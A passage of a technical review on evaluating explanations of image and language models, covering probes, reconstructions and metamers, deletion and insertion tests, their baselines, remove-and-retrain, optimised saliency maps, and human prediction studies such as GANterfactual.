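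Calling a detail "unused" also requires a threshold. If every change to a prompt alters the probabilities slightly, no detail is strictly unused. In the shape-and-colour example, the weight on colour is exactly 0, but in a trained model it might be 0.001. Changing the colour from 0.4 to 1 would then raise the score from 1.8004 to 1.801. An explanation can still reasonably call the colour unused if it states how large an effect must be to count as use.

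### How the layer changes the view

In the same example, a display based on Φ shows the colour. One step later, only the score of 1.8 remains, and samples based on it would vary in colour. Both displays are correct, but only the later one shows that this score doesn't depend on colour. Comparing samples from successive layers can therefore show where a model drops a property. Probes of AlexNet suggest such a loss, since their accuracy on shape fell in the layers that produce the classification.

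The decoder affects this comparison too. Shirakawa and colleagues reconstructed images from the layers of VGG19 in three ways. Adjusting pixels directly gave reasonable results up to about the 11th of its 19 layers. A weak assumption about the structure of images extended this to the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. The depth at which information seems to be lost therefore depends on the method. They argue that most of the layers preserve much of the input, which is probably right, but the generator may also have supplied some of the detail in the images from later layers.

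The last possible layer isn't a safe choice either, because Neukirch and colleagues' reconstructions were least reliable there.

### Testing use with interventions

Researchers can test whether a model uses something by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. Rombach and colleagues edited the glasses on a face in the input and measured how far FaceNet's identity embedding moved. Others change the activations instead, then run the rest of the model.

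One such method, amnesic probing, removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the method, which Elazar and colleagues developed in 2021. They repeatedly project the activations until linear probes can no longer find the property. In the shape-and-colour example, removing colour turns (0.9, 0.4) into (0.9, 0), and the first label's score stays at 1.8. Removing shape gives (0, 0.4) and a score of 0. Because any damage to the activations might affect the output, Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of randomly chosen directions for comparison. They found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how important that property was to the model's task.

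Probes can mislead even about what a representation contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features a probe used into those the language model also used and those only the probe used. Removing the shared features changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

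The mismatch can also go the other way. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. Someone choosing which layer to display by how easily the count could be read would have picked the final one.

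Interventions also have weaknesses. If a network stores the same information twice, removing one copy may not change its answer. An edit can also alter more than the intended property, as when editing gender in the face experiment changed hair length. Swapping activations shows that they affect the answer, but not what they encode. Reconstructions sampled from such an activation can suggest which property to change next.

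## Can deletion and insertion tests decide between the displays?

A heat map ranks the parts of an input by importance. Deletion and insertion tests check that ranking by removing or adding the parts in order and tracking the model's output. Papers on attribution methods often use these tests to decide which method is best. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both tests along with RISE because they wanted a measure that didn't depend on people's judgement of which map looks right.

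### How the scores work

A deletion test replaces the parts of the input with baseline values, starting with the part that has the highest attribution. An insertion test starts from an input made up entirely of baseline values and restores the original parts in the same order. If the input has d parts and T<sub>i</sub> is the set of the i highest-ranked ones, the scores are

Deletion = Σ<sub>i=1…d</sub> f(x with T<sub>i</sub> replaced)

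Insertion = Σ<sub>i=1…d</sub> f(x with everything except T<sub>i</sub> replaced)

Each sum is the area under a curve that plots the output against the number of steps. Many researchers divide it by d to get an average, which doesn't affect the ranking of the maps. A good map has a low deletion score, because the output fell quickly, and a high insertion score, because the output rose quickly.

The model f = 3a + 2b + c gives an output of 11 for the input a = 1, b = 2, c = 4. Replacing a with a baseline of zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing either b or c lowers it by 4. Gradient times input assigns these same numbers, so it ranks b and c ahead of a. The plain gradient is 3, 2, 1, so it ranks a first.

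| Order of deletion | Output at the start and after each step | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 11, 7, 3, 0 | 10 |
| a, b, c | 11, 8, 4, 0 | 12 |

Gradient times input does better on both the deletion and insertion tests. On the insertion test, its order gives 4, 8, 11, while the gradient's order gives 3, 7, 11. The two tests always agree for a linear model, because insertion adds the same amount at each step that deletion removes.

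The deletion and insertion tests can disagree for other models. Suppose the input to the word counter, with its score capped at 2, is "Dog bites man, man bites dog". One map ranks both copies of "bites" first. Another ranks one copy first and the other last, below "dog" and "man". In the insertion test, a single "bites" brings the score to 2, so both maps get a perfect result. In the deletion test, the scores after each deletion are 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 for the first map and 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 for the second, so only this test shows that the second map is wrong to rank one "bites" last.

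Step size also matters. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with images so large that the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of the pixels. A deletion test with equal steps removes all of that evidence in the first step, so the curve can't show whether the map ranked it first. The paper instead uses a logarithmic scale, which starts with much smaller steps.

### The baseline can decide the winner

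Now suppose the baseline for the same linear model is (0, 1, 3), so that "removing" a feature lowers its value by 1. Removing feature a lowers the output by 3, removing b by 2, and removing c by 1.

| Order of deletion | Output at the start and after each step | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 11, 8, 6, 5 | 19 |
| b, c, a | 11, 9, 8, 5 | 22 |

This time the plain gradient scores better, although the model, the input and both maps are unchanged. Both results are valid, because the zero baseline tests the effect of removing a feature and the other baseline tests the effect of lowering it slightly.

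Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models a zero baseline favours gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. They also argue that adding random noise between 0 and 1 favours plain gradients, but this proof has the sign wrong. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so "deleting" features from the example raises the output. Deleting in the order c, b, a gives outputs of 11.5, 12.5 and 14, which does better than a, b, c, with 12.5, 13.5 and 14. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the baseline.

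They found the same dependence in real networks. They tested more than 15 attribution methods on the image classifier ResNet50, with baselines that included noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed so much between baselines that a researcher could choose one to favour a particular method.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but probably for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by the distance from its representation to that of the nearest training image. The steps that produced 80% of the insertion score mostly used out-of-distribution images, while those that produced 80% of the deletion score mostly used images that the network could still treat as normal. An insertion test starts with a completely artificial image, so it may favor whichever map produces an in-distribution image soonest, whatever the baseline.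 Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as other researchers had proposed, did not make the rankings stable.

A good baseline should remove information without making the image strange, and none of the existing baselines tested did both well. The network often confidently assigned grey or black images to a class, even though they look empty to people. Realistic replacements have the opposite weakness, since Kolek and colleagues warned that they can put back the evidence that was removed. For example, if a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a generator may replace the snow with more snow, or add snow when it removes the dog.

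Picard and colleagues therefore proposed a baseline that the network itself treats as empty. They search for an image x whose activations Φ(x) just before the final layer are as close to zero as possible:

minimise ‖Φ(x)‖²

If the search succeeds, the final layer receives all zeros, so its output depends only on its own constants. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, which suggests that no single colour is empty for all of them. This baseline removed information more effectively than the others and stayed closer to the training data.

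The network's activations are close to zero only when the baseline fills the whole image. A deletion test places pieces of the baseline inside a photograph, and the network may respond to the mixture in ways that neither image would cause alone. Each network also needs its own baseline, so a difference between two networks' scores may come partly from their baselines.

### Training a new model on what remains

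Another way to deal with unusual images is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the mean colour, then trained a new network on the result. The new network had seen many such images, so a drop in accuracy was more likely to mean that the replaced pixels had held useful information.

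Retraining made a large difference, as it did in Carter and colleagues' tests with random pixels. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The original network therefore failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

Several popular methods did poorly in ROAR. Removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

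But ROAR doesn't test the model the map is supposed to explain. Suppose every training sentence with "bites" also contains "teeth", and the word counter gives points only for "bites". A correct map highlights "bites". If a researcher deletes that word everywhere and trains a new model, the new model can learn to use "teeth" and be just as accurate, which makes the correct map look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, so they test several levels of removal and look for a sudden drop.

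A map can also score well on ROAR because of its shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two ways of removing half the pixels from bird photographs without using the model. Networks were 70.99% accurate when trained on images with scattered pixels missing, but 28.15% accurate when trained on images with one random rectangle missing. A map that highlights compact areas therefore has an advantage, whether or not the model uses those areas.

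To test this, they blurred existing heat maps. Blurring can't add information about a model, because it uses only the finished map. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons, it lowered the new network's accuracy, which counts as a better ROAR score. The blurred maps also scored better in 78 of 81 comparisons under a variant designed to fix other faults in ROAR.

In their theoretical example, an image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and its label is the colour of the left pixel. Suppose half the models use the left pixel, the other half use the right, and every map correctly marks the pixel its model uses. Removing the marked pixel then removes the information about the label only half the time. A useless map that always marks the left pixel removes it every time, so it gets a better score. ROAR therefore favours maps that mark information about the label in the data, even when the model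 doesn't use it.

### Maps that support the wrong label

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) kept the original network but required more than a high insertion score. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues point out that the positions of the grey pixels in a masked image can push the network towards a label. For a photograph that a network correctly classified as a bird, they made a mask that gave "frog" an insertion score of 0.71, although the network gave "frog" a probability of almost zero on the full image.

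They borrow two terms from logic. A complete proof system can prove every true statement, and a sound one can't prove a false one. Here, the statement is that the model gives the image a particular label. Let p be the model's probability for a label on the full image, and let g be the average probability during an insertion test with a map made for that label. Leaving out small thresholds for labels with very low probabilities, the scores are

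completeness = min(g / p, 1), soundness = min(p / g, 1)

A method loses completeness if its map can't reproduce the model's confidence, and soundness if the map produces confidence the model didn't have. In one example, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13 for the same photograph. The last two columns give the worse of each method's results on the two labels.

| Method | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
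|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theirs, with stronger smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Theirs, with weaker smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| An earlier method | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

An ordinary insertion test covers only the first label, so the method with weaker smoothing would score better. That method also shows support for "desktop computer" that is more than twice the model's own confidence in that label.

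Soundness is a useful addition, but a low score doesn't always mean the map is wrong. The probabilities of all the labels add up to 1, so when one falls, at least one other must rise. If a photograph shows a computer on a desk, hiding the desk could reasonably make the model more confident about the computer. Then g would be higher than p even though the map had found real evidence.

### A high score by another route

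Concerns about these scores matter more now that researchers train systems to improve them. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion tests. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do much the same, and argue that anyone who accepts these curves as a measure of faithfulness should optimise them directly. Their maps also change when someone randomises the model's weights, as good maps should.

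In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion score to see what kind of map scores well. For each photograph, their program adjusts five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, to make the model's score for the original label as high as possible. It then averages the masks into one map.

These maps got the highest insertion scores of any method in the study, but they were fragmented and noisy. To find out why they scored so well, Zhang and McMillan looked at the channels of a late layer, which are groups of activations that each respond to one learned feature. For each photograph, they switched off the channels that most supported the original prediction, one at a time, until the probability of the label had fallen to half or less. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and calculated

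ρ = (insertion score with the channels off) / (normal insertion score)

If a map shows the evidence behind the original prediction, switching off these channels should remove much of the map's score. The table gives the results for the classifier VGG16 on ImageNet. Zhang and McMillan propose ClipGrad as the remedy.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
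| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |
| Optimised, with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 |
| Optimised, with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 |

Switching off the channels behind the original prediction left the optimised maps with 79% of their score, and 82% on ResNet50. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference to any method. Zhang and McMillan conclude that the optimised maps produce the right label through other features of the network, an effect they call pathway rerouting.

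Some of the label's score might survive simply because the program pushes it as high as it can, leaving enough evidence to keep the probability high even after the channels are off. Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They gave the program a completely black image and had it try to produce each of the other 999 ImageNet labels in turn. It succeeded for 94.7% on VGG16 and 97.1% on ResNet50. The masks blend the image with a replacement colour, so they can create a pattern that triggers a label even when there is nothing in the picture. Such a method would probably also fail Gupta and colleagues' soundness test.

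The table also shows a more basic problem, which is that the two tests favour different methods. Integrated gradients had the worst insertion score and the best deletion score, while the maps optimised for insertion had the reverse. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, also got different winners from the two tests for models that outline objects. They found that insertion tended to favour broader maps, and they advise against ranking by insertion alone.

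ClipGrad restricts the program's search for masks. At each step, the program calculates how the activations should change to raise the score. The strict version blocks any change that would move an activation further from its value for the original photograph. The looser version blocks only increases in activations that were zero or negative for the photograph.

The strict version reduced ρ to the level of ordinary methods and succeeded on only 0.1% of the labels in the black-image test. The maps also lost much of their advantage, as their insertion score fell from 0.729 to 0.512 on VGG16 and from 0.849 to 0.590 on ResNet50. With the looser version, the scores fell less, to 0.566 and 0.626. All four constrained scores were still above those of every standard method in the comparison.

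No single check was enough to detect rerouting. Another version of ClipGrad had an acceptable ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but produced 95.2% of the labels from a black image. On a vision transformer, the researchers hid image patches instead of switching off channels. There, ρ was 0.453 for the optimised maps and slightly higher for two standard methods. Zhang and McMillan also warn that switching off channels can create unnatural activations, so ρ has a baseline problem too.

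### The same problems in text

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested heat maps for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that a map ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. A map's win rate is the percentage of random sets that it beats, so a map no better than chance should score about 50%.

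In one example, a map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The highlighted pair beats 92% of the random sets when the other words are deleted, but 68% when they are replaced with other words, which produces "gorgeous a seductive an". The table gives three results for maps based on attention.

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion (%) | Win rate with replacement (%) |
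|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama-3.2, the same kind of map looks either very good or worse than random, depending on how the researchers alter the other words. The 44-point gap was the largest they found. On short texts where deletion gave the higher win rate, the median gap was 1.7 points. Changing the method moved 5 of the 28 attention results across the paper's threshold for positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting the results of both methods, which is sensible because agreement like Qwen's is much better evidence than either result alone.

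The comparison with random words is just as important, because removing almost any words changes the output. In the deletion tests on English text, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random. Measuring only how much the output changed could have hidden this.

Huang and Chan (2026) found another way for a map to get an undeserved score in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Some recent tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution. These tests keep more of the text when a map has higher attributions overall, so the model's output stays closer to the original.

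Suppose one map gives three words attributions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second keeps 0.89. Huang and Chan raise each map's attributions to a power that makes the average number of kept words equal. Squaring the first map's attributions gives the second map's, so the two would score the same after this adjustment.

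They also offer a version of the test that freezes the model's attention at its values for the original text. In an ordinary test, attention can shift to other words when some are missing. Freezing it prevents this, so the test measures what the words contributed under the original attention pattern. Like ClipGrad, this version uses the model's internal state for the unaltered input as a reference.

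### What the repairs rely on

The two recent fixes for images both use the model's internal representation to judge a heat map on the original input. Picard and colleagues use the activations before the final layer to decide what counts as an empty image. Zhang and McMillan use the channels behind the original prediction to decide whether a high score is genuine. Under Møller and colleagues' definition, the score can be the similarity between a hidden layer's activations for the altered and original inputs, instead of a label's probability.

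This weakens one argument for showing the original, which is that anyone with the photograph and access to the model's output can test the explanation. They can cover the highlighted region and see the output fall, but they can't tell whether the network processed the evidence in its usual way. Readers still don't necessarily need to see the representation, because an engineer can use the activations to check a heat map and then show a doctor only the map and the X-ray.

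But the tests can't compare that heat map with a model's view, because both tests need a ranking of the input's parts and the word counter's unordered list doesn't rank anything. They also can't score the list for showing that word order made no difference, because deleting words never changes the order of those that remain. Comparing the two displays requires a test that also works for reconstructions.

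### Scoring a reconstruction by feeding it back

Researchers can turn the earlier check, running a reconstruction back through the model, into a score. If x is the original input and x̂ is the reconstruction, two errors measure how well they match:

output error = |f(x̂) − f(x)|

activation error = ‖Φ(x̂) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

The activation error is necessary because very different inputs can produce the same output. If "Dog bites man" is reconstructed as the word "dog" written six times, the output error is 0 but the activation error is 3.

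A copy of the original would get a perfect score on this test without showing anything about what the model discarded. It produces the same output and activations as the original, so both errors are zero at every layer of every model. Even Neukirch and colleagues' best reconstructions would do worse, because they sometimes changed the classifier's top prediction.

The reconstruction score for natural language autoencoders has a similar problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the score compares the rebuilt activation with only one target, so a description doesn't have to rule out alternatives. Testing whether a description can be used to pick the right activation from a set would help with vague descriptions, but a word-for-word quotation of the prompt would do very well on that test too. Anthropic's version that quoted the end of the text already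 scored nearly as well on reconstruction as an ordinary one.

A useful test therefore also has to reward a display for removing what the model ignores. One way is to require the same display for any two inputs with the same representation:

if Φ(x) = Φ(x′), then display(x) = display(x′)

For the word counter, "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" must therefore produce the same display. The table shows how some possible displays do on all three criteria.

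| Display for "Dog bites man" | Output error | Activation error | Same for "Man bites dog"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the sentence | 0 | 0 | No |
| Its words in alphabetical order, "bites dog man" | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Only "bites" | 1 | 0.82 | Yes |
| "dog" six times | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| A blank page | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Only the alphabetical version meets every criterion. It removes exactly what the model lost, because all six orderings of the words produce the same display. If the six orderings are equally likely, a copy reveals log₂ 6 (about 2.6) bits about the order that the word counts don't contain, while the alphabetical version reveals none.

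The blank page shows why the errors still matter. Tests for heat maps have the same problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports that a map that marks everything can get the best possible score for preserving the model's confidence, while a map that marks nothing gets the best score for simplicity. Researchers therefore combine such measures, but the paper constructs naive maps that do well on both at once. A combined score for reconstructions would need the same scrutiny.

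The requirement is harder to apply to a large network, which may never give two natural inputs exactly the same activations. Researchers could instead compare the displays for a photograph and a metamer, a synthetic image with nearly the same activations. They would have to choose how closely the activations must match, as with ε for a preimage.

A decoder that receives only the activations meets the requirement automatically. The test is more useful for detecting displays that take information from outside the activations, such as Zeiler and Fergus's projections, which reuse positions recorded from the original image.

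Even this requirement doesn't penalise a display for showing details that the representation keeps but the rest of the model never uses. If a layer keeps the whole photograph, a perfect decoder will return the whole photograph and pass. To reward a display for leaving out unused details, a test must also intervene on the representation and specify which question the display should answer. In the earlier shape-and-colour example, a display that explains the first label's score should omit the colour, while one that explains the choice of label should include it.

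These criteria could help researchers choose between two decoders, but they can't decide between the original input and what the model kept of it. If a test scores displays only on matching outputs and activations, no display can beat the original. If it also requires displays to leave out everything the model lost, the original fails whenever the model has lost anything. A person contesting the word counter's warning would have good reason to reject the second test, because it penalises a display for showing who bit whom.

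## Which display lets people predict the model

Researchers can also compare displays by showing them to people and asking them to predict what the model will do. An explanation that merely looks convincing is less likely to pass this test. But people can often predict an accurate model without any explanation, by giving the right answer themselves. A good test therefore includes some of the model's mistakes, or has people predict something less familiar than its final label.

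Nobody appears to have published the most direct comparison, in which one group sees reconstructions, another sees heat maps, and both predict the same model's decisions. Existing experiments each cover part of it.

### Predicting a single unit

In each trial of the main task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), people saw nine images that strongly activated a single channel of Inception V1, an image classifier, and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly.

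The examples were either photographs or synthetic images, which a program made by adjusting pixels until the unit's activation was as high or as low as possible. The ten people in the first experiment were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images. With no examples, they did little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

A second experiment, with 23 people, also tested the effect of showing only one example. There was no significant difference between people who knew this kind of network well and people who didn't. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) then repeated the main comparison online with 260 people.

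| Experiment | Correct with photographs (%) | Correct with synthetic images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people | 92 | 82 |
| Second experiment, 23 people, 18 examples | 91 | 72 |
| Second experiment, one example | 73 | 65 |
| Online replication, 260 people | 84 | 65 |

The result also holds for other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 units from nine models with more than 1,900 people. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in every model for which the researchers tried both.

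All these experiments used the easiest possible questions, with one photograph from each end of the unit's range. For two of the models, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested people on slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the explanations were photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when they were synthetic images. The 92% is therefore a best case, and knowing what activates a unit most seems to do little to help people predict how it responds to an ordinary picture.

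### Predicting the effect of a change

People may also choose the right photograph for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the example photographs would show whole dogs, and someone who concluded that the unit detects dogs would still pick the right photograph most of the time. Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images avoid the problem by isolating the feature that causes the activation.

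To test this, Zimmermann and colleagues made two copies of a photograph and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. People had to say which copy activated the unit more. Five groups of 50 people each saw different examples beforehand.

The group with no examples was right 60% of the time, and the group with synthetic images 68%. The groups with photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images were right 66% to 67% of the time. So photographs no longer had an advantage, and synthetic images had no clear one either. Always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have scored about 63%.

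The partly blurred photographs are the closest of these displays to a heat map. The researchers blurred everything except the patch that mattered most to the unit, so people could see where the important feature was. This helped no more than the whole photographs did. The unit may have responded to only one property of that patch, such as its colour, and the blur couldn't show which.

### How these images differ from reconstructions

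The synthetic images in these experiments aren't views of any particular input. If a<sub>u</sub>(x) is the activation of unit u and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, the program that makes a strongly activating image looks for the x that maximises

a<sub>u</sub>(x) − R(x)

A reconstruction has to match the activations of a particular original input. Suppose one unit of the word counter counts "bites". The ten-word text that activates it most is "bites" written ten times, regardless of which sentence a reader wants explained, whereas a reconstruction of "Dog bites man" would contain "bites" only once.

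The photographs were other inputs that activated the same unit, much like the similar cases that Lipton suggests as explanations. They weren't the original input of a decision either, so the experiments don't show that people would predict a classifier better from a photograph than from a reconstruction of it. The experiments are good evidence for the narrower claim that nobody should rely on a generated picture until it has beaten a few well-chosen real examples.

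*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible reason for the poor results of synthetic images. In Inception V1, images made to activate units in the last layer take very different paths through most of the network than natural images do. A reconstruction that matches the original at the chosen layer avoids this problem from that layer on, but earlier layers may still process the two images differently.

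### Metamers made from noise

A metamer is a kind of reconstruction, because its activations nearly match those of a natural input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people could recognise metamers of images and sounds. Their program starts from white noise and works much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, but they left out the penalty for unnatural images because such penalties can hide how far a model's invariances differ from a person's. They accepted a metamer only if the model gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random natural inputs matched each other.

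For images, people chose among 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair", so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For speech, they heard a two-second clip and named the word in the middle from a list of 793, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. The researchers tested ten image models and two speech models, with about 20 people in each experiment.

Metamers from early layers looked or sounded much like the originals, and people recognised them. Recognition fell from layer to layer. It was close to chance for the last layers of the image models, although the models recognised these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many of these late image metamers looked like noise, and the late speech metamers sounded like it. People's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so the metamers don't seem to have suggested some other object.

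Models that learned without labels gave similar results, as did two networks trained on stylised images. The latter result seems to conflict with Rombach and colleagues' samples, in which a network trained on such images turned a sketch into a realistic picture of its subject. But Rombach and colleagues' generator had learned to produce natural objects, while Feather and colleagues' search could return any pattern of pixels that matched.

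### Unreadable displays and unexpected invariances

These results could mean that the model's view is a poor explanation at late layers. The model gives a metamer the same label as the original, so people who can't name the object in the metamer can't predict the model's answer from it. Carter and colleagues' sparse pixels had the same problem, since networks classified them easily and people couldn't. The original photograph would do much better in this test, but mostly because people and classifiers usually agree about ordinary photographs, so the result wouldn't show that the photograph explains the model's decision.

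The other interpretation is that the unreadable display is itself a finding, because it shows that the network treats a photograph of a dog and a patch of noise as nearly the same thing. Someone who saw only the photograph would never suspect this. The word counter has a small version of this problem, because it gives "dog" written six times the same score as "Dog bites man". The repeated word explains almost nothing about why the model flagged the original sentence, but an engineer could still learn from it that the model can wrongly flag a text that doesn't mention biting.

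Feather and colleagues also tested each model's metamers on other models, and the results support this second reading. The other models generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard network, and the metamers that people found hard were also hard for other models. Much of what the metamers show therefore seems to be peculiar to one network. Changing the network also helped more than we would expect if the search itself were ruining the images.

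The most successful change was adversarial training, in which researchers slightly alter training images to cause errors, then teach the network the correct labels. It made late metamers clearly easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. A penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels also helped with a standard network, but less than adversarial training. Even the best late metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images.

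The network responds the same way to every image in the preimage, which includes the original photograph and probably many other natural pictures as well as noisy metamers. Natural-looking samples are therefore probably more useful to a reader who wants to know how the model handles ordinary photographs.

Readability alone is also a bad goal. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers, because it would lose no information.

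A model can also respond to changes that people miss. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered photographs step by step and asked people whether they could see the change. People were less sensitive to changes based on a network's early features than to those based on its late ones. So a view of an early layer may look right to people and still contain details they can't see.

### Making the images easier to recognise

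In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the peculiarities of single networks by matching several networks at once. Their program cycles through a group of networks, adjusting the image for each one for ten steps at a time. With a group of convolutional networks, this produced recognisable metamers even for layers 80% of the way through. It failed with groups of ordinary transformers, and with groups of adversarially trained transformers it produced natural-looking images that were still hard to recognise.

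These results were evaluated with other networks and standard measures of image quality. That is a reasonable first test, since Feather and colleagues found that people and models tend to recognise the same metamers, but it doesn't test whether people can use the results.

Ensemble metamers have a larger problem if the aim is to explain one model. They show what several networks have in common, but a reader who wants to predict one network may need to know how it differs from the others. Suppose a researcher looks for a text that matches "Dog bites man" in both the word counter and a second model that keeps word order. The only match is the original sentence, which is easy to read but doesn't show that the word counter ignores order.

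Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used a search that doesn't need gradients. Given an image x₀, it looks for another image x that changes the activations at a chosen layer as much as possible while keeping the activation of one later unit nearly the same:

make ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖ large and |a<sub>u</sub>(x) − a<sub>u</sub>(x₀)| small

A metamer keeps the first quantity small, so it shows what information has been lost by the time the input reaches a layer, whereas these images show what the chosen unit ignores in the information the layer still holds. For the word counter's final score, "dog" written six times would be a good example.

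Changing the pixels as much as possible mostly altered brightness and contrast. Changing a middle layer altered texture and colour, and changing a deep layer altered things like viewpoint or the number of objects. In one test, these changes still lowered the unit's activation by 34% on average.

Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People recognised images from an adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard one. When the search changed deeper layers, images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise, while those from the standard network became easier.

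This supports Feather and colleagues' result about adversarial training. The experiment compared two networks, not the two methods, so it doesn't show that the new method produces more readable images than a search for metamers. The program also used a generator trained on natural images, which probably made the images easier to recognise.

### Generated images against heat maps

People predicted a classifier's confidence much better with Shitole and colleagues' graph of partly covered photographs than with heat maps, but the graph contained only original pixels. For language models, Karvonen and colleagues found that adding descriptions of activations to the transcript did not improve predictions, though AI agents made those predictions, not people.

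The closest comparison involving generated images is *GANterfactual* (2022), which used counterfactual images. These show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The researchers trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, then two generators, one to make healthy lungs look diseased and the other to do the reverse. Converting an X-ray and then reversing the conversion had to restore the original, which encouraged the generators to leave the rest of the body unchanged.

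To make the images reflect this particular classifier, the researchers added a penalty for failing to change its answer. If C(x) gives the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia", and G makes healthy lungs look diseased, the penalty is

‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²

This penalty is zero only if the classifier is certain that the new image shows pneumonia. Adding it and its counterpart for the other generator raised the share of counterfactuals that changed the classifier's answer from 37.8% to 94.7%.

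The user study had 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care. One group saw counterfactuals, another heat maps from LIME, and a third heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back through its layers to score the pixels. Everyone also saw the original X-ray and could move a slider to change it gradually into the counterfactual or add the heat map.

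Participants predicted the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays. The researchers chose six that it got right and six that it got wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by diagnosing the patients correctly. After each prediction, participants saw the classifier's answer.

The counterfactual group predicted the classifier much better, averaging 1.47 standard deviations above the LRP group and 1.55 above the LIME group. Its members were also better at describing what the classifier looked for, which was cloudiness in the lungs. People with heat maps often mentioned other regions, such as the abdomen or spine. Yet the LIME group didn't trust the classifier significantly less than the counterfactual group did.

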